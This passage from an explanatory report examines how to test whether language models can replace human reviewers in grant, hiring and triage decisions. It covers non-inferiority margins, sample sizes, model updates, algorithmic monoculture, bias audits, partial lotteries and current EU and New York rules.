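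The average correlations in the UK study give a rough idea of how this would work. The correlation is 0.24 between two reviewers and 0.19 between the model and a reviewer. A panel of two reviewers and the model contains one human pair and two mixed pairs, so its average agreement is (0.24 + 2 × 0.19)/3 = 0.21. This loss of 0.03 is within the margin of 0.1 × (1 − 0.24) = 0.08, so the model would probably pass. It would clearly fail as a replacement for a panellist at the final stage, where agreement would fall from 0.38 to 0.22, a loss of 0.16 against a margin of 0.06. The panellists did, however, have the advantage of reading the reviews first.

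The same model and reviewers pass this test but fail the earlier one, which used a margin of 0.10. Neither margin is inherently correct, so an organisation has to choose and justify its own before it sees the results.

A margin that grows with disagreement becomes too generous when people hardly agree. When human agreement is 0.10, replacing one of three people with random numbers lowers agreement by only 0.07. That is within the margin of 0.09, so the random numbers would pass the test. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend the test only where human agreement is at least 0.2.

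The study tried 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With the default prompt, models passed the test in 71 of 201 cases. One image dataset had known correct answers. On that dataset, nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as people, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This is good evidence that the test works, though none of the datasets involved selecting people or funding proposals.

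Some tests instead require *equivalence*, meaning that the model must be neither much worse nor much better than a person. Such a test would reject a model that agrees with the panel much more than the panel's own members do, which makes sense if an organisation wants to preserve different points of view. Omar and colleagues found that a model could pass their main test by following the majority and ignoring a smaller group of raters. They suggest testing each group separately when its views matter.

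### How many past cases are enough?

The 95% interval for a correlation *r* from *n* files is approximately

r ± 1.96 × (1 − r²) / √n

For correlations near 0.3, this gives an interval of about ±0.15 with the 142 Swedish applications that Sandström and Thelwall used and ±0.04 with the 2,267 UK ones. Halving the interval takes four times as many files. The last column shows the interval for the difference between the model and a UK reviewer when one reviewer is left out, assuming the difference is −0.07 at every sample size.

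| Files | Interval for a correlation near 0.3 | Interval for a difference of −0.07 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±0.25 | −0.40 to 0.26 |
| 142 | ±0.15 | −0.27 to 0.13 |
| 500 | ±0.08 | −0.18 to 0.04 |
| 2,267 | ±0.04 | −0.12 to −0.02 |

With 50, 142 or 500 files, the interval includes zero, so an ordinary significance test would find no significant difference between the model and the reviewer. This doesn't show that they are equally good, because with 142 files the data are also compatible with a model that hardly agrees with the other reviewers at all. A supplier could make a finding of "no significant difference" more likely by running a smaller study. In a non-inferiority test, a smaller study makes the model more likely to fail.

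In four cases in Omar and colleagues' experiments, the model also failed because the result was too uncertain, even though the panel that included it agreed at least as well as the human panel.

A model exactly as good as a UK reviewer would need to be tested on roughly 1,000 proposals to have an 80% chance of passing with a margin of 0.10, or about 4,000 with a margin of 0.05. Leaving out each reviewer in turn reduces these numbers somewhat. A hospital needs far fewer cases because nurses agree much more closely than reviewers do. If the nurses' scores correlate at 0.8, about 270 patients are enough for a margin of 0.05.

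Omar and colleagues report that about 100 items are often enough. That figure comes only from models that passed with 300 items, so it excludes any that needed more. For a funder whose reviewers barely agree, 100 proposals may not be enough.

Messing points out that scoring more items does not reduce the uncertainty that comes from the choice of prompt and judging model. In two of Messing's applications, standard errors that ignored this uncertainty were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones. An audit of 10,000 files with one prompt can therefore give very precise results for that prompt that are misleading about another.

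### After a model update

An audit applies only to the version tested, because a newer model's order effect may be weaker, stronger or reversed. Fixed pass marks are especially risky when the model changes. Roy and colleagues found that the pass mark that best matched each model's own decisions to shortlist or reject was 53 for MiniMax-M3, 56 for Nemotron-3-Ultra and 73 for both DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-OSS-120B. An employer that switched models but kept a pass mark of 60 could change who gets an interview without noticing.

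Kishore recommends recording the version and date of every run, saving the raw output, and using open-weight models where possible, because companies update their own models without notice. An organisation can also keep a reference set of perhaps 50 past files and score it before each selection round. If the new scores correlate less with the old ones than repeated runs did with each other, or if their average shifts, the organisation should repeat the full audit before using the model again. It should do the same after changing the prompt or the application form.

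If staff keep adjusting a failed procedure and retesting it, an inadequate version may eventually pass by chance. A model that is worse than a panellist by exactly the margin has a 2.5% chance of passing one test. If staff tried ten such models, each on new files, the chance that at least one would pass is 22%. If they reused the same files, they might also fit the prompt to those particular cases. After a failure, the organisation should test the revised procedure on new cases and report the failed attempts along with the one that passed.

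## Is it enough to match a human panel?

If a model has passed the checks in the previous section and agrees with a panel about as well as another panellist would, the case for using it is that it saves experts' time and exposes applicants to roughly the same risk of a wrong decision. Panels are slow and expensive, and they often contradict one another. At NeurIPS, one committee rejected about half of the papers that another had accepted.

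They could spend that time on the close cases. A funder that gives each of 200 proposals three reviews needs 600 reviews. In the earlier example, ten runs of the model left 57 proposals with uncertain results. If all 600 reviews went to those 57, each would get about ten. With reviewers whose scores correlate at 0.24, as in the UK data, the average of ten reviews has a reliability of 0.76, compared with 0.49 for three. The real gain would be smaller, because borderline proposals differ less in quality and some reviews should go to spot checks of the rest.

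A model is also easier to investigate than a panel. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, point out that discrimination may be easier to detect and remove when outcomes depend directly on one algorithm's ranking. An auditor can have a model, but not a panel, score the same 500 files again with different names.

### When everyone uses the same model

This argument compares one model with one panel. But many employers may use the same model, and it will then make the same mistakes about the same people at each of them. *Algorithmic monoculture* is the use of the same algorithm, or very similar ones, by many decision-makers.

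*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models firms that can rank candidates themselves or use a shared, more accurate algorithm. It shows that two firms may each do better by choosing the algorithm, yet together hire worse people than if they had ranked candidates independently, because two independent judgments contain more information than one judgment used twice. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) proposes that even different products will tend to reject the same people if they share components.

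The largest study of real applicants covers screening algorithms that use games, not language models. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4.2 million applications to 156 employers that used the screening company pymetrics between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played online games, and an algorithm for each position recommended them or not. On average, an algorithm did not recommend 41.8% of its applicants. Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4% were recommended for none.

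If ten positions each independently rejected 41.8% of applicants, only about one in 6,000 people who applied to all ten would be rejected every time. Bommasani and colleagues also looked at an earlier experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 made-up applications to 108 large US employers. The number of applicants rejected by every employer was close to the number expected by chance.

That comparison probably exaggerates the effect of monoculture. The invented applicants were meant to be equally appealing, so employers had little reason to agree about them. Real applicants differ, so even independent judges will often reject the same weak ones. The normal model used earlier shows how much agreement produces the 4%.

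| Ten employers who each reject 41.8% | Applicants whom all ten reject |
|---|---|
| Unrelated scores | 0.02% |
| Scores that correlate at 0.24, as between UK grant reviewers | 1.1% |
| Scores that correlate at 0.43 | 4% |
| One model with one cut-off | 42% |

A correlation of 0.43 is only slightly higher than the 0.38 between UK grant panellists. People who apply ten times may also be weaker than average, since successful applicants stop looking. Bommasani and colleagues had no measure of applicants' quality, so they could not separate shared errors from shared good judgment. When they ran a sample of 939 applicants through 495 of the company's models, at least 52 models recommended each person.

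Language models may agree with each other more closely than human reviewers do. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) had 20 models score 60 résumés for 30 jobs. They then simulated 20 employers who each used a randomly chosen model and interviewed the top quarter of applicants. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if employers had selected at random and 75% if they had all used the same model. So using different models helps a great deal but falls far short of independent judgment. Some of the 20% were probably poor candidates for the job.

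Kim and colleagues also measured each model's errors against their own ratings of some of the résumés. The errors of two typical models from different companies correlated at about 0.65, and the errors of more accurate models correlated more strongly. Mistakes in the human ratings may account for part of this correlation, because each one counts as an error that all the models share.

The most recent study, *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026), separates agreement about merit from shared bias. The researchers had ten open-weight models choose between pairs of candidates in 76 occupations. They counted a candidate as excluded if at least nine models picked that candidate less than half the time. If each model had favoured one of the two at random, about 1% of candidates would have been excluded. The actual rate was 5.6% for base models, which are trained only to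 continue text, and 17.3% for versions of the same models that were trained further, including to follow instructions.

Most of the extra agreement came from something other than demographic bias, probably the candidates' qualifications. The further-trained models' decisions more closely tracked how well candidates fit the job. But eight of the ten also became less favourable to older applicants. They excluded 20.1% of candidates over 45 and 14.5% of those under 35. The candidates were short invented profiles, so rates for real résumés may differ.

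### Does a shared model leave more people out?

Hedden and Raghavan reply that monoculture does not change the number of jobs. If 100 people compete for 90 jobs, ten won't get one, whatever method the employers use. A candidate rejected by one firm can also still be hired by another. Once the first firm has hired the top candidate, the next firm hires the runner-up from the same ranking. The exclusion rates above measure exclusion from recommendations, interviews or picks, not from jobs.

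When Kim and colleagues gave each simulated employer one post to fill, a shared model had some advantages for applicants. Those who found work got jobs they liked more, because the top candidates could choose among several offers. The number of applications people could send also mattered less. Applying to 30 employers instead of one roughly doubled the chance of getting a job when all employers used the same model, but multiplied it by about seven when they chose at random.

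This answers the worry about how many people lose, but the same people may still keep losing. Suppose each new panel has a 30% chance of funding a certain unusual proposal. Over three rounds with different panels, the proposal has a 66% chance of being funded at least once. A model that marks it down for being unusual will reject it all three times. Hedden and Raghavan reply that a decent algorithm responds to changes in a candidate, such as new qualifications, and that a varied set of algorithms may also keep rejecting the same people. But new qualifications don't help much if the model marks someone down for their age.

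In a simulation of a market with 1,000 candidates, firms hired better people when each made its own estimate than when all shared one equally accurate estimate, because relying on a single estimate loses information. Firms did best when all the separate estimates were averaged into a shared ranking. In principle, a shared system can therefore avoid the problem by combining many different judgments, but language models may not be different enough for this to work. In a study of school science answers, the average of three models made about as many errors as the best one alone.

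For Hedden and Raghavan, perhaps the most compelling objection to a shared model is that its mistakes about the people it rejects may never be discovered. If it wrongly rates a type of candidate as weak, nobody hires such people, so nobody sees evidence that the rating was wrong. Separate decision-makers try different candidates and so learn more between them.

### A stable ranking can be unfair every time

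The pymetrics algorithms always give the same score for the same game results, and the company tries to remove bias from each algorithm. Bommasani and colleagues still found racial disparities when they applied the US *four-fifths rule*. Under this rule, a group's selection rate warrants scrutiny if it is below 80% of the highest group's rate and the difference is statistically significant.

Across all positions, the algorithms recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which passes. When the researchers checked each position separately, 10.6% of positions failed for Black applicants, and those positions received 26% of Black applicants' applications. A tool can therefore look fair overall even when there are gaps in some jobs.

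Human panels discriminate too, so one could defend a model that discriminates no more than they do. A fair comparison needs outside evidence, such as later outcomes, because a model can score well on agreement by copying the panel's bias, the risk already seen with the Swedish fellowships.

Differences in selection rates are also hard to detect in a single competition. If the true rates are 50% for one group and 40% for another, the ratio is exactly 0.8. An employer would need nearly 400 applicants in each group for an 80% chance of finding a significant difference, and most vacancies have far fewer.

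Changing the name or graduation year on the same file and rerunning the model is more efficient, since every file then serves as its own comparison. Bone and colleagues did this with eight versions of each candidate. Their models tended to favour women and Black candidates as well as younger ones, so an auditor who looked only for the familiar forms of discrimination would have missed part of the pattern. This method finds only the direct effects of a name or date, so an employer also needs to check selection rates to find disadvantages that come through other parts of the file.

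### Reasons and appeals

A rejected applicant may accept that every method makes mistakes and still want to know the reason for the decision. The reason can reveal a factual error in the file or an illegal ground for rejection, and it can show the applicant what to improve.

A language model can write a page of reasons for every applicant, which is more than most employers offer, but that text is not a reliable record of what produced the score. If the stated reason for a rejection is lack of experience, the employer can test it by adding the missing experience to the file and running the model again.

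Many people object to leaving the decision to a machine in any case. In a Pew Research Center survey of US adults in December 2022, 71% opposed letting AI make final hiring decisions. Respondents were judging a general idea, well before current models, and were not told that the AI was as accurate as a recruiter.

In *Fair or Flawed?*, Sikimić (2025) argues against fully automated grant review, partly because it could neglect diversity and the exploration of new ideas. Sikimić would let applicants write rebuttals and reviewers override the model.

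An appeal should correct specific errors, such as a qualification that the model missed, and average any new review with the existing ones. Letting a new review decide the appeal alone would be less fair, because reviewers disagree so much. If two reviewers' ratings correlate at 0.24, the second would put 42% of the proposals from the first's bottom half into the top half. If a better second review were enough to win, anyone who appealed would have a good chance, and the people who didn't appeal would lose out.

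### Drawing lots between close cases

An organisation can draw lots when neither a model nor a panel can separate two candidates. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024) defend this in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, using an idea from the philosopher John Broome. If several people have a claim to something that only one can have, a lottery respects each claim by giving each person a chance.

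Hedden and Raghavan object that job candidates do not have equal claims, because some are better qualified. This is a good argument against a lottery among all applicants, but a much weaker one against a lottery among those near the cut-off, where nobody can tell who is better qualified.

Lotteries would also reduce the harm from monoculture. Suppose ten employers use the same model, and it always places a certain applicant among the close cases. If each employer holds a separate lottery that selects half of its close cases, the applicant has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being rejected by all ten. Lotteries would not help an applicant whom the shared model wrongly places far below the cut-off.

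Several funders already use partial lotteries. The British Academy, the UK's national academy for the humanities and social sciences, has awarded its Small Research Grants this way since 2022. Its fellows check each application against a quality threshold, and the academy draws the winners from the roughly 60% that pass. The academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025) gives results for the first three years. Applications rose from about 600 a round to more than 1,100. Researchers of Asian or Asian British heritage went from 13% to 19% of applicants and from 11% to 17% of award holders.

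Most of that second increase came from the change in who applied. The group's share of awards was 85% of its share of applications before the lottery and 89% after it. The trial had no control group, so other causes may have contributed. The lottery spares the fellows from ranking the good applications, but they now have far more applications to read.

Rejected applicants seem more willing to accept the decision when grants are awarded by lottery, according to the head of the academy that runs one such scheme (*Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars*, Times Higher Education, 2025). This suggests that people can tolerate a decision that comes without reasons specific to them if they know in advance how it will be made. However, the evidence comes from the academy itself, and the grants are only £10,000.

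In 2017, the Volkswagen Foundation began a different kind of trial in its "Experiment!" programme. A jury chose some projects, and the foundation drew others by lot from the remaining suitable applications, according to its *Partially Randomized Procedure*. In the interview *High level of acceptance for project selection by lot*, Dagmar Simon says that grant recipients thought the draw gave riskier research a better chance. Their opinion is weak evidence because they benefited from the selection, and Simon considered it too early for general conclusions.

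Another German programme held the lottery first and reviewed only the proposals drawn. *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation* (2025) estimates that this cost 68% less than ordinary review. Satisfaction was high, but only about half of the applicants preferred it to ordinary review. The saving comes from not reading most of the proposals, so an excellent proposal is no more likely to reach the reviewers than a poor one.

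### What the rules require today

The closest thing to a required test of stability comes from psychological testing. The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which three US professional bodies last revised in 2014, are professional guidance, not law, and set no minimum reliability. But they say that when a test sorts people into categories, its users should have an estimate of how many people would get the same result a second time, which is the cut-off check from the previous section.

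Jum Nunnally's textbook *Psychometric Theory* gives a stricter, well-known rule of thumb that tests used for important decisions about individuals should have a reliability of at least 0.90, and preferably 0.95. Even at 0.95, repeating the test would replace 10 of 100 people selected from 200 under the normal model. The most reliable grant panels described earlier reached only about 0.65. By that standard, a model that only matched such a panel would be too unreliable to decide anyone's case alone.

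The EU's AI Act classes systems for recruitment, university admission and the triage of emergency patients as high-risk, but does not list the assessment of research grants. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate and robust, and to perform consistently on both throughout their lifetime. Providers must state how accurate their systems are, but the Act sets no figure and does not specify a test in which the same files go through the system twice. A system could be equally accurate every month and still select many different people from the same files.

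These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but amendments that came into force in July postponed them, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the new date is 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Triage software that is part of a medical device may fall under the later date. Systems already on the market can get a grace period.

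New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use automated hiring tools to have an independent bias audit every year. The auditor compares selection rates by sex and by race or ethnicity. If the tool gives scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. The law sets no pass mark, and the auditor does not have to run the tool twice or check that it picks good candidates. With enough applicants, a tool that chose people at random would get nearly perfect audit results, because it would select each group at about the same rate.

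Bommasani and colleagues add that the city's guidance appears to let auditors merge data from several employers, which could hide the gaps they found in single positions. They also cite research showing that the law has had limited effect, because employers can decide whether it covers them.

UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) is changing its procedures before it has evidence on AI assessment. Under its strategy, it aims to cut grant processing times by at least half by 2031, and it began introducing the strategy's eight measures in October 2026. Most of them involve people. Staff will test an initial sort in which they can reject weak applications, more applicants will review one another's proposals, and riskier awards may involve an interview. UKRI also plans fewer applications in some competitions and larger, longer grants in others. As Salmon notes, larger grants raise the stakes for each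 application, so an unstable ranking would do more damage.

The eight measures do not include a lottery, and the announcement sets no reliability threshold for AI. UKRI's planned trial on past applications will measure how closely a model agrees with the original panels, including any biases they had. If UKRI also ran the model several times on the same applications, changing their order and the prompt each time, it would learn how many applicants' results depend on chance.
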